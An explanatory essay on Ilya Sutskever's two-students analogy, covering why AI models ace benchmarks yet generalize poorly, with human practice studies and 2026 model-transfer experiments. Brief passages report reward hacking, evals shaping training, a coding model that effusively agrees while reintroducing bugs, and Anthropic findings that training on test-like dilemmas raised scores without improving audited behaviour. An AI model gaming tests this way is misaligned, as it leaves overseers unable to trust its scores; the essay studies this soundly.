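# Sutskever's two-students analogy for AI models that ace tests but generalize poorly

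## What did Sutskever say, and what was he trying to explain?

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever used the two-students analogy to explain why AI models did very well on hard tests but often disappointed the people who put them to work. One student practises competitive programming (timed contests to write programs that solve set problems) for 10,000 hours. Another practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever thought AI models were like the first student.

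Sutskever helped build AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off much of the later work on neural networks. He co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until he left in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which aims to build a safe superintelligent system without selling other products along the way. He made the two-students comparison in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, released on 25 November 2025.

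### How developers train and test a model

A model here is a neural network, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Developers begin with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict a huge body of text. They don't have to think hard about which text to include, because they use more or less everything.

Reinforcement learning (RL) comes afterwards. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that it scores higher. Sutskever told Patel that in the basic version, the model may take thousands or even hundreds of thousands of steps to reach a solution. The solution's grade is then used to train the model on every step, so the model learns nothing until it has finished. A value function would shorten the wait by estimating, partway through a task, how well the task is going. Sutskever gave the example of a chess player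 who loses a piece and knows at once that something went wrong, without having to finish the game.

Someone has to choose the tasks for RL training. An RL environment is a set of tasks, with a way of scoring attempts, that developers build to train a model. An eval, or benchmark, is a fixed set of tasks that people use to score and compare models. The same few hundred programming problems with an automatic checker could serve as either one, depending on whether developers train on them or only use them to measure models.

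Generalization means doing well on cases that differ from those in training. Transfer is the change in performance on one kind of task that comes from training on another, and it can be positive, zero or negative.

### The puzzle

Patel had remarked that the models seemed smarter than their economic impact would imply. Sutskever agreed and called this one of the very confusing things about them. He said the models passed hard evals, but their economic impact seemed "dramatically behind".

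Sutskever's example came from vibe coding, in which a user describes a program in ordinary language and a model writes the code. The user points out a bug, and the model agrees effusively, fixes it and introduces a second one. When the user points out the second bug, the model apologises and brings back the first. This can go on indefinitely. Sutskever said he was not sure how that was possible in a system that could also do such impressive things. This is an anecdote, and he gave no figure for how often it happens, though Patel did not dispute it.

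Sutskever offered two possible explanations. One, which he called "more whimsical," was that RL makes models a little too single-minded and narrowly focused, so they fail at basic things even while becoming more aware in other ways.

Sutskever's other explanation was about the people who design the training. With RL, unlike pre-training, developers must decide what to train on, and they can build an enormous range of environments. Sutskever had heard that all the companies have teams that produce new environments and add them to the mix. He suspected that these teams want the model to look good at release, so they take ideas from the evals and look for training that would help on them. He thought people did this inadvertently, and he did not accuse anyone of training on the test questions themselves. His account was an informed guess about other companies' habits. He had worked inside OpenAI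 until 2024, but he introduced his description of the environment teams with the words "from what I hear".

Training models with the evals in mind would do little harm if skills carried over well. A model that practised contest problems would become a better programmer overall, and its contest score would overstate its ability somewhat but still be a useful measure of it. Sutskever seems to have seen this, because he said that such training could explain a lot when combined with inadequate generalization. He also conceded that people do not yet understand what they mean by the gap between eval performance and real-world performance.

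Patel joked that the human researchers were the ones doing the real reward hacking, a term that normally describes a model getting a high score without doing what its developers wanted. He then described two ways to respond if becoming superhuman at coding contests does not give a model better taste or better judgement about how to improve a codebase. One is to widen the range of environments so that developers train and test for those things as well. The other is to ask why getting better at contests did not also improve the model's taste, and to look for a method that lets a model learn from one environment and improve at something else.

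The choice between these readings matters in practice because companies already know how to add environments, while getting models to learn more from each one would take a discovery. Adding environments is expensive, but it could work fairly well even if transfer stays poor, as long as enough of the tasks people want done have their own environments.

### The two students

Sutskever answered with the analogy, choosing competitive programming because Patel had just mentioned it. One student decides to become the best competitive programmer and practises for 10,000 hours. They solve all the problems, memorise all the proof techniques, learn to implement every algorithm quickly and accurately, and end up among the best. The second student thinks competitive programming is cool, practises for perhaps 100 hours, and also does really well. Sutskever asked which student would do better later in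 their career. Patel said the second, and Sutskever agreed.

Sutskever said models are much more like the first student, "but even more". Developers who want a model to be good at contests gather every competitive programming problem ever written, create more by altering existing ones (data augmentation), and train the model on all of them. The model becomes a great competitive programmer that can readily use every technique. Sutskever found it intuitive that such preparation "would not necessarily generalize to other things".

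Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours. Sutskever replied that the second student has "it", the "it" factor, but did not say what "it" consists of. He said he had known someone like that as an undergraduate, so he knew such people exist.

Patel then asked how pre-training fits the analogy. He suggested that it might resemble the 10,000 hours of practice, which the model gets without extra effort because the practice problems already appear somewhere in the training text. On that reading, pre-training may generalize no better than RL does, and it would not supply the second student's "it", the broad background that makes 100 hours enough. Sutskever neither accepted nor rejected this. He said pre-training's strengths are that the data is plentiful and natural, a projection of what people think and do onto text. But he said it is very hard to work out how a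 model relies on that data, and he did not think pre-training had a human analogue at all. When Patel proposed childhood and evolution, Sutskever granted some similarity to both but said the differences were large. A fifteen-year-old, he said, has seen a tiny fraction of the data and knows much less than a model, but knows it more deeply.

The comparison is incomplete. A real model has already been trained on much of what people have written before it starts its 10,000 hours of contest practice, and neither student has read anything close to that much.

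### Three claims

Sutskever's remarks contain three separate claims, and people who repeat the analogy tend to run them together.

| Claim | Content | Words from the interview |
|---|---|---|
| A | Developers steer training towards the tests, so scores overstate ability. | "people take inspiration from the evals" |
| B | Narrow training transfers poorly to other tasks. | "would not necessarily generalize to other things" |
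| C | Models generalize and learn worse than people, at a fundamental level. | "generalize dramatically worse than people" |

The analogy illustrates B. Claim A belongs to the earlier passage about the teams that build RL environments, and the analogy doesn't depend on it. The first student's contest results correctly show that the student is one of the best competitors, but it would be a mistake to infer a brilliant career from them.

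Even B can be read in two ways. In the milder version, contest practice simply doesn't help with other work (zero transfer), and Sutskever's "not necessarily" implies no more than that. His whimsical explanation goes further, because if RL makes a model too single-minded to do basic things, the training has done some damage (negative transfer).

Sutskever made Claim C about eighteen minutes after the analogy, at the end of a discussion of value functions. He expected value functions to make RL more efficient, but thought that anything done with them could also be done without them, only more slowly. He considered generalization more fundamental. Patel divided the claim into two parts. The first is sample efficiency, meaning how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. The second is how easily one can teach the learner what one wants. A junior researcher, for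 example, picks up a mentor's way of thinking from conversation and shared code, without a scored curriculum. Patel connected this second part with continual learning, which means learning from experience after deployment. Sutskever argued that people learn better than models even in mathematics and coding, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them.

C does not follow from the analogy, because both students are human. If practice can make a person a narrow specialist, then a model may be narrow because of how developers trained it, and its narrowness would not show whether it is a worse learner than a person given the same training. Models might also need far more practice than people do even if narrow training transferred rather well.

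The second student's "it" brings C to mind. That student practised less than the first but was also, apparently, more gifted, since 100 hours were enough to do really well. Either difference could explain the better career. Perhaps the 10,000 hours crowded out a broader education, in which case the fault lies in the training. Or perhaps they did no harm and the gift alone decides who has the better career, in which case the fault lies in the learner, which is much closer to C. Sutskever did not say which he meant.

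Sutskever treated poor generalization as a separate fact about the models that makes eval-driven training harmful, not as a result of that training. Press coverage can lose this distinction. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), for example, reported that researchers often unintentionally optimise models for particular benchmarks, and that this impairs generalization in the real world.

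### Alignment, timing and the follow-up on X

Later in the interview, Sutskever tied generalization to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the values people want them to. He said one could argue that alignment is hard because a system's abilities to learn human values and to optimize them are both fragile, and he asked whether these were not all instances of unreliable generalization. If they are, a method that made models generalize as reliably as people would help with safety as well as usefulness. But he raised the idea only as questions, which he said could not yet be answered.

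Patel asked when a system might learn as well as a human and, as a result, become superhuman. Sutskever said 5 to 20 years, which from late 2025 means roughly 2030 to 2045. He imagined something like a superintelligent fifteen-year-old, eager and rather ignorant. It would not already know every job, but would learn to be a programmer or a doctor by doing the work.

The interview drew the most attention for Sutskever's remarks on scaling, which means improving models by adding data and computing power. He called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and said the field was now back in an age of research. Within days he posted a follow-up on X. According to The Decoder's paraphrase on 28 November, he wrote that scaling current technology will keep bringing improvements and progress will not stall, but "something important" will still be missing. The outlet described this as walking back his comments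 about the end of scaling.

That is about half right. In the interview he had already said that current methods would "continue to improve" and still would not be "it", and that a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference without transforming everything. The post repeats those points. But he had also told Patel that what people were doing would "go some distance and then peter out". When Patel spoke of the current approach stalling out, Sutskever went along with the phrase and said the companies would then all resemble one another, with stupendous revenue and perhaps no profits. Saying that progress will not stall retracts that, or at least its wording. His belief that something is missing, which is what matters for claim C, did not change.

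Sutskever would not tell Patel what the missing thing was. He said he had many opinions about how to train models to learn as people do, but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely" and this was one of them. SSI is betting entirely on such ideas existing, so Sutskever has a stake in C, and outsiders have had little evidence to check it against. According to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026), by late July 2026 the company had raised more than $7 billion but had not yet released a notable model or research paper. Nvidia, the chipmaker, was investing after a rare look at the secret research, and reported that SSI had reached significant milestones. Sutskever said the company now had research "worthy of scaling up".

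## Does the comparison hold for people?

Asked which student would have the better career, Patel answered "The second", and most people would probably say the same. Simple arithmetic can justify that answer without assuming that practice does harm.

In an invented example, a person's score in any field equals their aptitude plus 10 × log10(hours of practice), so each tenfold increase in practice adds 10 points. Both students score 90 in programming contests and then spend 1,000 hours learning a new field.

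| | First student | Second student |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of contest practice | 10,000 | 100 |
| Contest score | 90 | 90 |
| Points from practice | 40 | 20 |
| Aptitude | 50 | 70 |
| Score after 1,000 hours in the new field | 80 | 100 |

The second student scores 20 points higher in the new field, although practising did the first no harm. To reach 100 there, the first student would need 100,000 hours, more than most people work in a lifetime. In Sutskever's version, the first student became one of the best in the contests while the second just did really well. Under this formula, the second still has more aptitude if their contest scores are less than 20 points apart.

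The same score is weaker evidence of aptitude when more practice went into it. An employer who saw only the two scores of 90 could not tell the students apart, but one who also knew their practice hours could work out that practice supplied 40 of the first student's points and only 20 of the second's.

All this assumes that aptitude is general. If the second student had a gift only for contest problems, an employer could infer very little about their career from their 100 hours of practice. The example also treats contest practice as worthless in the new field, but the second student would still do better if every hour of it counted in full. The first student would then have 11,000 hours and score about 90, while the second would have 1,100 hours and score about 100. So someone can agree with Patel and also believe that practice transfers perfectly, and the answer "the second" is therefore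 no evidence for claim B, that narrow training transfers poorly.

Many people take the analogy to mean that the extra 9,900 hours made the first student worse at other things, a stronger, causal claim that the analogy doesn't need. Practice might do this by narrowing how a person thinks, or by using up time that could have gone into learning something else. Testing the claim would require comparing people of equal aptitude. If both students had an aptitude of 70, both should reach 100 after 1,000 hours in the new field. If the one with 10,000 hours of contest practice reached only 90, the practice would have done harm. Sutskever's students seem to differ in aptitude as well as in hours, so we can't tell from their careers whether practice did harm.

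### How far practice explains skill

In 1993 Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer asked violinists to estimate how much they had practised. The best group averaged more than 10,000 hours by the age of 20, and the least accomplished group about 4,600. Malcolm Gladwell later popularised the "10,000-hour rule", the idea that expertise takes about that much practice.

Later research found a weaker link between practice and skill. *Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) pooled 88 studies with 11,135 participants. Deliberate practice, meaning structured activity designed to improve performance, had an average correlation of 0.35 with skill, so it accounted for about 12% of the differences in skill between people. The share was 26% in games, 21% in music, 18% in sports, 4% in education and below 1% in professional work, though the last figure came from only 321 people.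 These are the percentages as first published; a *Corrigendum* (2018) later amended the paper.

Two people could therefore reach the same level with very different amounts of practice. Macnamara and colleagues cite a study of chess masters whose practice ranged from a little over 3,000 hours to more than 23,000. That is a ratio of about 8 to 1, while Sutskever's students differ by 100 to 1. Even the master who practised least had practised about thirty times as long as the second student. Doing "really well" may require less skill than earning a master's title, but if it doesn't, the second student is very unusual.

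Aptitude doesn't account for all the variation that practice leaves unexplained. Some of it will come from teaching, starting age or measurement error. People remember their past practice badly, and the results varied greatly with how practice was measured. Practice accounted for 20% of the variation in studies that relied on interviews and 5% in those that used logs. The correlations also cover only skill in the activity people practised, so they can't show whether practice helped or hurt anything else.

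### Programming contests and jobs at Google

One piece of evidence from Google seems to fit the analogy almost perfectly. Peter Norvig, then the company's director of research, said in a talk that winning programming contests had counted against people in a model of job performance there. He said this was because contest winners were used to solving problems fast, while the job rewarded people who slowed down and made sure things were right.

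Bartholomew Furrow, a former engineering lead for Google's Code Jam contest, described the study in *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers* (2017). In the mid-2000s a team at Google built a machine-learning model to find which features of employees predicted good performance, and it gave a negative weight to taking part in contests. Furrow gives no sample size. The model had no feature for doing well in contests, so the winner of a major tournament got the same label as someone who had lost at a regional event. The features were also correlated with one another, which makes the weight on any single one hard to interpret.

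Norvig has since withdrawn the finding. He wrote that the correlation appeared in a small initial data set and went away when Google gathered more data. He concluded that anyone who collects data on many rare events will find some spurious correlations and can then make up a story about them.

The main objection to the original claim also applies to much better studies. Suppose a company hires anyone whose contest and interview scores add up to at least 150. A candidate who scored 95 in contests needs only 55 in the interview, while one who scored 60 needs 90. Among the people who barely qualified, those with the highest contest scores did worst in the interview. If interviews measure anything useful, these people may well be the weaker employees, even if contest skill and job skill go together among programmers in general. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox.

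*Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively with being good on the job* (2015), a blog post, shows the effect in simulated data. Contest skill and "what really matters" had a slight positive correlation among all applicants. When the simulated company hired perfectly, the correlation among its employees was still positive, at almost 0.2. When the company gave contests too much weight, the correlation turned negative. Google may have given contests too much weight as well. Furrow recalls getting an internship there after one phone interview, with a physics degree, a good Code Jam finish and no experience.

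Norvig similarly reported that getting the worst possible score from one interviewer was among the best predictors of success at Google. His remark comes from Peter Seibel's book *Coders at Work* and is reproduced in the post *Interviewing* (2010). Seibel pointed out that such a person must have done well enough on something else. The correlation doesn't mean that failing an interview makes people better engineers.

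### Mathematical olympiads and research

*Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) avoids part of this problem because its sample doesn't depend on later success. It covers all 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, between 1981 and 2000, and tracks what they went on to do in mathematics.

Participants with higher scores went on to do better in mathematics. The average score was 16 out of 42. Among people from the same country and year, each extra point was associated with a one percentage point higher chance of earning a mathematics PhD, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. Ten extra points therefore correspond to a ten percentage point higher chance of a PhD, which is large given that about 22% of all participants earned one. Points on the harder problems were stronger predictors than points on the easier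 ones. Gold medallists with mathematics PhDs were fifty times as likely as graduates of the top ten PhD programmes to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

This counts against the idea that excelling in contests is a bad sign for later work. But olympiad problems and mathematical research are fairly similar, and people who left for other careers appear in the data only as people who published little or no mathematics. More importantly for this question, Agarwal and Gaule did not measure hours of practice. By "talent" they mean problem-solving ability in the teenage years, whether innate or trained, so the first and second students would look identical in their data.

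Agarwal and Gaule did consider whether harder training, as in the invented example, could explain why participants from low-income countries went on to produce 34% fewer publications than participants from rich countries with the same score. If those from low-income countries had trained harder for the olympiad, the same score would imply less ability. They doubted this explanation because rich countries presumably have better training camps and materials. Weaker universities or a greater need for well-paid work could also explain the gap, and Agarwal and Gaule could not say which explanation was right.

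### Early specialists and late bloomers

The best support for the causal claim comes from *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025), a review published in *Science* a few weeks after Sutskever's interview. It combined 19 datasets covering 34,839 top adult performers in sport, science, music, chess and other fields. Young stars had usually specialised early and practised their own discipline heavily, but the pattern reversed among adults. World-class athletes had practised their main sport less than athletes who reached only national level, and had practised other sports more, on average two of them over nine years. Nobel laureates had worked in more fields and had more outside pursuits than winners of national prizes. The differences in breadth were moderate, at 0.39 to 0.58 standard deviations depending on the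 domain.

Early success predicts adult success, even though the review's most quoted figure is that early and later top performers are "nearly 90%" different people. In sport, 18% of international-level juniors went on to compete internationally as adults, and 28% of international-level adults had done so as juniors. Very few young athletes compete internationally, and Güllich and colleagues calculate that those who do are 49 times as likely as everyone else to reach the same level as adults. Some mismatch between the top performers on two measures is normal, even when the measures are closely related. The essay *Why the tails come apart* gives the example of baseball pitches, where the ball that leaves the pitcher's hand fastest is usually not the one that crosses the plate fastest.

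Critics have attacked the reversal among adults with the same objection raised against Norvig. Michel Nivard, quoted in the Danish blog post *Selektions bias* (2025), argues that early and adult performance are positively correlated in the population, and that the negative relationship among the elite is "the mechanical consequence of selection". The preprint *Studying the Best Can Mislead* supports this with simulations and with data on chess players and athletes followed over time. It reports that predictors of success in the wider population can weaken or reverse among the very best, and that the result depends heavily on who remains in the sample and how narrowly the elite is defined.

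Güllich and colleagues had already argued that neither a narrow range of ability nor the tendency of extreme scores to drift back towards the average could explain why the relationship turns negative. Selection of Nivard's kind can explain it, but only under some conditions. If skill follows ordinary bell curves and people enter the sample purely for their adult performance, selection weakens a positive relationship without reversing it. It could reverse the relationship if, for example, early success also helped some people get into the sample. This might be true of Nobel nominees, since a brilliant early paper can lead to a nomination by itself. Nivard's objection therefore casts doubt on the causal reading without refuting it, and selection may explain the negative relationship in some datasets but not others.

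The review is also an imperfect match for the two students. Nearly all the adults in it had practised a great deal, so it includes nobody like the 100-hour student. It also mostly measures success in the discipline people specialised in, whereas Sutskever asked about a career beyond contests. Specialising early may keep a swimmer from getting as fast as they could have without hurting their later career in another field.

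Güllich and colleagues offer three untested hypotheses for why breadth might help. People who try several disciplines may be more likely to find the one that suits them. They may be less likely to burn out, get injured or miss out on other things. Or varied practice may make them better learners. Only the last would mean that breadth improves learning itself. It would also give Patel an answer to his question about what the second student was doing before the 100 hours, and it would mean that a person can partly acquire the "it" factor.

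The selection objection also applies to Sutskever's two students, who are in the story only because they did very well in contests. Among people who did equally well, those who practised less must have had more of something else that helped. That is why the second student, who practised less, seems likely to have the better career. It also means that this better career would not show that practice harmed the first student.

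### Does practice in one field help in another?

Psychologists call it far transfer when training in one field improves performance in a distant one. Chess is a popular test case. Sala, Burgoyne and colleagues (2017), in *Checking the academic selection argument*, pooled studies that compared chess players with non-players and found that the players did better on cognitive skills related to intelligence. Such comparisons can't show whether chess trained those skills or whether people who already had them were more likely to take up chess and stick with it.

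Researchers could randomly assign some people to chess lessons and test everyone before and after, but they can't assign people to 10,000 hours of contest practice and then follow their careers. They can come much closer to this with an AI model, because they can test the same model before and after narrow training.

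## Does training a model on narrow tasks help it with others?

A system based on one of Nvidia's models is about the closest anyone has come to building Sutskever's first student. At the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for high-school students, it scored 535.4 points out of 600, while the best human scored 498.27. The run was unofficial and used up to 760 Nvidia processors, but the system kept to the contestants' limits on time and submissions and had no internet access.

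In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) describe how they trained this system and a smaller, earlier model. They gathered 22,000 problems from two decades of contests and from online programming sites. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger model, wrote 1.2 million worked solutions, and the smaller model learned to imitate them in three passes. A student would have to finish a solution every ten seconds to read them all three times in 10,000 hours. The team then used RL on 2,847 of the problems, rewarding only programs that earned full marks.

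The smaller model scored 130 points on the 2025 olympiad problems, which the team had kept out of the training data, before any of this training. Imitating a stronger model raised its score to 280. RL, in which the model attempted problems and received a grade, most resembles a student's practice, but it added only 11 points, for a score of 291. The model reached 468, enough for a gold medal, when it could submit ten programs per problem, see the scores and try again, for five rounds.

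Ficek and colleagues tested these models only on contest problems. The gains carried over from the olympiad to two other sets of problems, but both of those are also competitive programming, and the team warns that its findings may not hold outside that field. These results don't show whether the training made the models better or worse at ordinary software work.

A model may not have to specialise to do well in contests, either. With one attempt per problem, the smaller model earned 48.5% of the points on the 2025 problems, while GLM-5.2, a general-purpose model, earned 66.0%. The team used GLM-5.2's solutions to train the system that later beat the best human. GLM-5.2 was probably trained on many contest problems too, but as one part of much broader training. OpenAI built a specialised system, o1-ioi, for the 2024 olympiad, and its later general-purpose model, o3, passed the gold threshold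 under the official submission limit.

In July 2026 an OpenAI system beat every human finalist at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan, solving all five problems in the algorithm division, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*. It was an exhibition match at an event OpenAI sponsored. The Decoder calls the system an AI agent, which could mean either a contest specialist or a general model. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* reports that OpenAI's 2025 entrant was an internal model trained to be especially strong at reasoning. That training sounds broader than contest practice, but the 2026 winner may have been a different kind of model.

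### One experiment, step by step

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested two fairly small models before and after training them on mathematics. Qwen3-14B-Base had only been pre-trained, while Google had already trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to follow instructions.

Both models went through RL on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. At each step the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 512 problems. A checker marked only the final answers, and the procedure judged each solution against the other 15 for the same problem. After 200 steps, or about 1.6 million attempts, Cheng and colleagues compared the trained models with the originals on 18 benchmarks, 14 of them outside mathematics. Some of the scores, in per cent, were:

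| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| Advanced science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
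| Refusing harmful requests (WildGuardTest) | 74.0 | 66.3 | 77.1 | 75.9 |

Outside mathematics, Qwen improved on eight benchmarks and got worse on six, while Gemma improved on four and got worse on ten. On eight of the fourteen, the same training raised one model's score and lowered the other's. Some of these changes are too small to mean much. The largest, Qwen's rise from 11.8% to 53.6% on a reading-comprehension test, may be misleading because the model probably seldom answered in the expected form before the training.

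Training on mathematics made both models somewhat worse at following instructions and at refusing harmful requests. This is the kind of damage we would expect if Sutskever's "whimsical" explanation were right. But Gemma lost only about one point on each of those tests, and Qwen gained nearly 12 points on planning from the same training.

Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results by splitting the model's work into two stages: it picks a strategy, then carries it out. RL makes the strategies that earned rewards in training more likely, and this preference spills over to new tasks that resemble the training problems. In an idealised version of their theory, the model ends up using only the favoured strategies, in the same proportions as before. Its chance of picking a strategy that works on a new task is then

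P(works) = P₀(favoured and works) / P₀(favoured)

where P₀ is the probability before training. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model facing a new task would choose strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and that mathematics training favoured A and B. After training it chooses A 62.5% of the time, B 37.5% and C never. If only B works on the new task, the chance of picking it rises from 30% to 37.5%. If only C works, the chance falls from 20% to zero.

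The team also looked for this narrowing in Qwen's solutions to 240 questions. Over 16 attempts at each question, the average number of distinct strategies fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. However, about 13% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts. Some of those strategies may be new, or the original model may have used them too rarely for them to appear in 16 attempts.

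### Why the results disagree

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, found that training a model on logic puzzles substantially improved its mathematics. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) on four kinds of puzzle, without any mathematics problems, and then tested it on 100 very hard mathematics problems. The share it solved at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32) was 16% at the start, 23% after the model had imitated another model's puzzle solutions, and 29% after RL on puzzles. It was 36% when they replaced ordinary RL with a version that gave a bonus for correct but unusual solutions.

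They added the bonus because ordinary RL had made the model more single-minded. In its mathematics solutions, tentative hypotheses had become 70% less common and backtracking 80% less common, while unbroken runs of calculating and checking had grown longer. Sutskever's guess about single-mindedness seems right for this model, but its mathematics still improved.

Pass@32 is a generous measure, because a model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts. So the puzzle training brought more problems within the model's reach, but the rise from 16% to 36% doesn't mean that the model could solve them reliably. The bonus helped only modestly when the model had a single attempt.

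Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Domains Interact* that some skills improved little unless the model trained on them directly. They trained each copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 problems from one subject (mathematics, science, logic or puzzles). Accuracy on logic problems rose by 77 points after logic training but by only 4 to 13 points after training on another subject. Accuracy on puzzles rose by 27 points after puzzle training and by 2 to 4 points after training on another subject. Mathematics accuracy, however, rose by 18 to 26 points whichever subject the model trained on.

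Both studies therefore found that training on puzzles helps with mathematics, but Yang and colleagues found that training on mathematics helps little with puzzles. They suggest this is because pre-training covered a lot of mathematics but few problems like those in their logic and puzzle sets. If that is right, practice on almost anything can bring out mathematical ability the model already has, whereas the model must learn the puzzles mostly from scratch. It would also count against Patel's suggestion that pre-training resembles the first student's 10,000 hours, because pre-training would be supplying the second student's broad background. But this is only a hypothesis about the pre-training data.

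The same idea could explain a large gain in coding. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 mathematics problems, almost none of which involved programming. Its score on HumanEval, a test of writing short functions, rose from 58.5% to 82.9%. Most of that gain seems to have had little to do with mathematics, because the score rose almost as much, to 82.3%, when they trained the model on chat requests instead, with another model grading the replies.

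Some apparent transfer may also come from how researchers measure the starting point. On MATH500, a standard mathematics test, Yang and colleagues recorded about 40% before training and 66% after training on mathematics. Yin and colleagues, using a different set-up, recorded 71.6% for the same model on the same test before any training. The model therefore already had much of the ability, and part of the 26-point gain that Yang and colleagues found may come from learning to answer in the way the test requires. Yin and colleagues found smaller gains on MATH500, of 6 to 9 points, but they checked the mistakes and found that most of the improvement was in reasoning.

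Yang and colleagues' science results need the same caution. Before training, the model answered about 10% of the four-option questions correctly, less than the 25% expected from guessing. Mathematics training raised its score to 20%, but the gain may only mean that the model had begun to give more answers in a usable form.

Training also seems to help less with tasks that differ more from the ones trained on. Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, tested mathematics-trained models on requests that need little formal reasoning, such as writing an article, and found limited gains, though RL left the models with a more even set of skills than imitation did. In Yin and colleagues' tests of open-ended conversation, mathematics training raised the model's win rate against a reference model from 4.3% to 29.9%, but training on chat requests raised it to 61.2%.

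Claim B therefore fits skills that pre-training probably covered thinly and tasks very different from those the models practised. It fits mathematics and coding much less well, since these models often improved at them after practising something else.

The models and training runs in these transfer experiments are all small compared with those of the leading companies. Each of Yin and colleagues' main runs took about three hours on one machine with eight processors. Most of the models also had no RL before the experiment. A leading company's model has already had a great deal, so it has probably already made the easy gains that come from a first round of practice on almost anything. Gemma, which had already been through some later training, gained less outside mathematics than Qwen did. That fits this explanation, but the two models differ in many other ways.

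### Would more varied environments help?

Patel initially thought developers could deal with poor transfer by training models in a wider range of environments. This works for skills that developers know they want and can grade. Yin and colleagues replaced half of the mathematics problems in a model's training with chat requests, and used the same grading model for both. The trained model kept almost all of its mathematics score, and its win rate in conversation rose from 34.3% to 54.0%.

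Adding training in one subject can help with another. Cheng and colleagues trained a second copy of Qwen on the mathematics problems plus 5,000 coding problems. It scored 46.2% on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, against 33.1% for the mathematics-only copy, and 30.2% against 23.6% on a contest coding test. But mathematics training alone had already lowered the model's score for following instructions to 59.6%, and the copy trained on both subjects scored lower still, at 56.7%.

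The order of training matters too. Yang and colleagues' model scored 38.3% on science after science training, but 25.4% after they then trained it on mathematics. When they trained it on mathematics first and science second, it scored 40.8% on science. A company that keeps adding environments may therefore need to keep training its model on the old ones, or mix them all together from the start.

Training on varied tasks might also make a model better at tasks it wasn't trained on, which would be far more useful to developers. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 100 simple games that display the board as a grid of text symbols. Its score on 3,100 reasoning problems from a separate collection rose from 56.0% to 63.5%. The same model scored 62.3% when trained instead on 100 mathematics problems, and 59.0% when trained on 100 coding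 problems.

Training on games has a small lead over training on mathematics, though probably not by chance, since the 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 2.0 points. The setup of the comparison may explain part of the lead. A game can start from a new position every time, while a mathematics problem stays the same, so 100 games can offer much more varied practice than 100 problems. On harder tests of contest mathematics and fixing real software, the changes after game training were inconclusive.

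Yin and colleagues found little benefit from variety alone. They compared training a model on 5,000 mathematics problems with training it on 5,000 questions from many fields, with answers checked automatically in both cases. The mixed questions led to slightly lower scores on the MATH500 mathematics test and slightly higher scores on the HumanEval coding test. General-Reasoner, another team's version of the same model trained on 46 times as many mixed questions, scored about the same in mathematics and coding but 11 points higher on advanced science.

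None of these studies varies only the number of environments, as a proper test of Patel's first reading would require. They support adding environments for the skills a developer wants, but are only weak evidence that variety improves performance on everything else.

### Training a model to behave well

Sutskever had asked whether the difficulty of alignment might be a case of unreliable generalization. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have tested how far training in good behaviour carries over. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) describes experiments on older Claude models, using a test that puts the model in fictional dilemmas and records whether it misbehaves.

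Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the model's score, but separate audits found no such improvement in its behaviour. Developers who had looked only at the test would have thought the model behaved better than it did. Sutskever suspected a similar problem with capability training.

Training the model to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas carried over much better. It cut the model's misbehaviour in the fictional dilemmas to almost nothing, even though giving advice is a different task from facing a dilemma oneself. Stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why. Teaching the model reasons may have worked better than having it rehearse the right responses, much as a student who understands a proof can use it in new problems.

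Anthropic has not solved the problem, however. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey wrote in the company's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

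## Do models still fall short of their scores, and of people?

Sutskever's account of how companies choose training tasks was partly hearsay, but Andrej Karpathy, another former OpenAI researcher, soon described the same habit more bluntly. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy (2025) wrote that he had lost trust in benchmarks that year. A benchmark usually needs answers that a program can check, as does much of RL, so developers can easily turn a benchmark, or close imitations of it, into training tasks. Karpathy said that teams "inevitably" build training environments that closely resemble the benchmarks, and that models become unusually strong at those kinds of tasks. Sutskever thought people did this inadvertently, whereas Karpathy called training on the test set "a new art form". Karpathy named no company and didn't estimate how much the practice raises scores.

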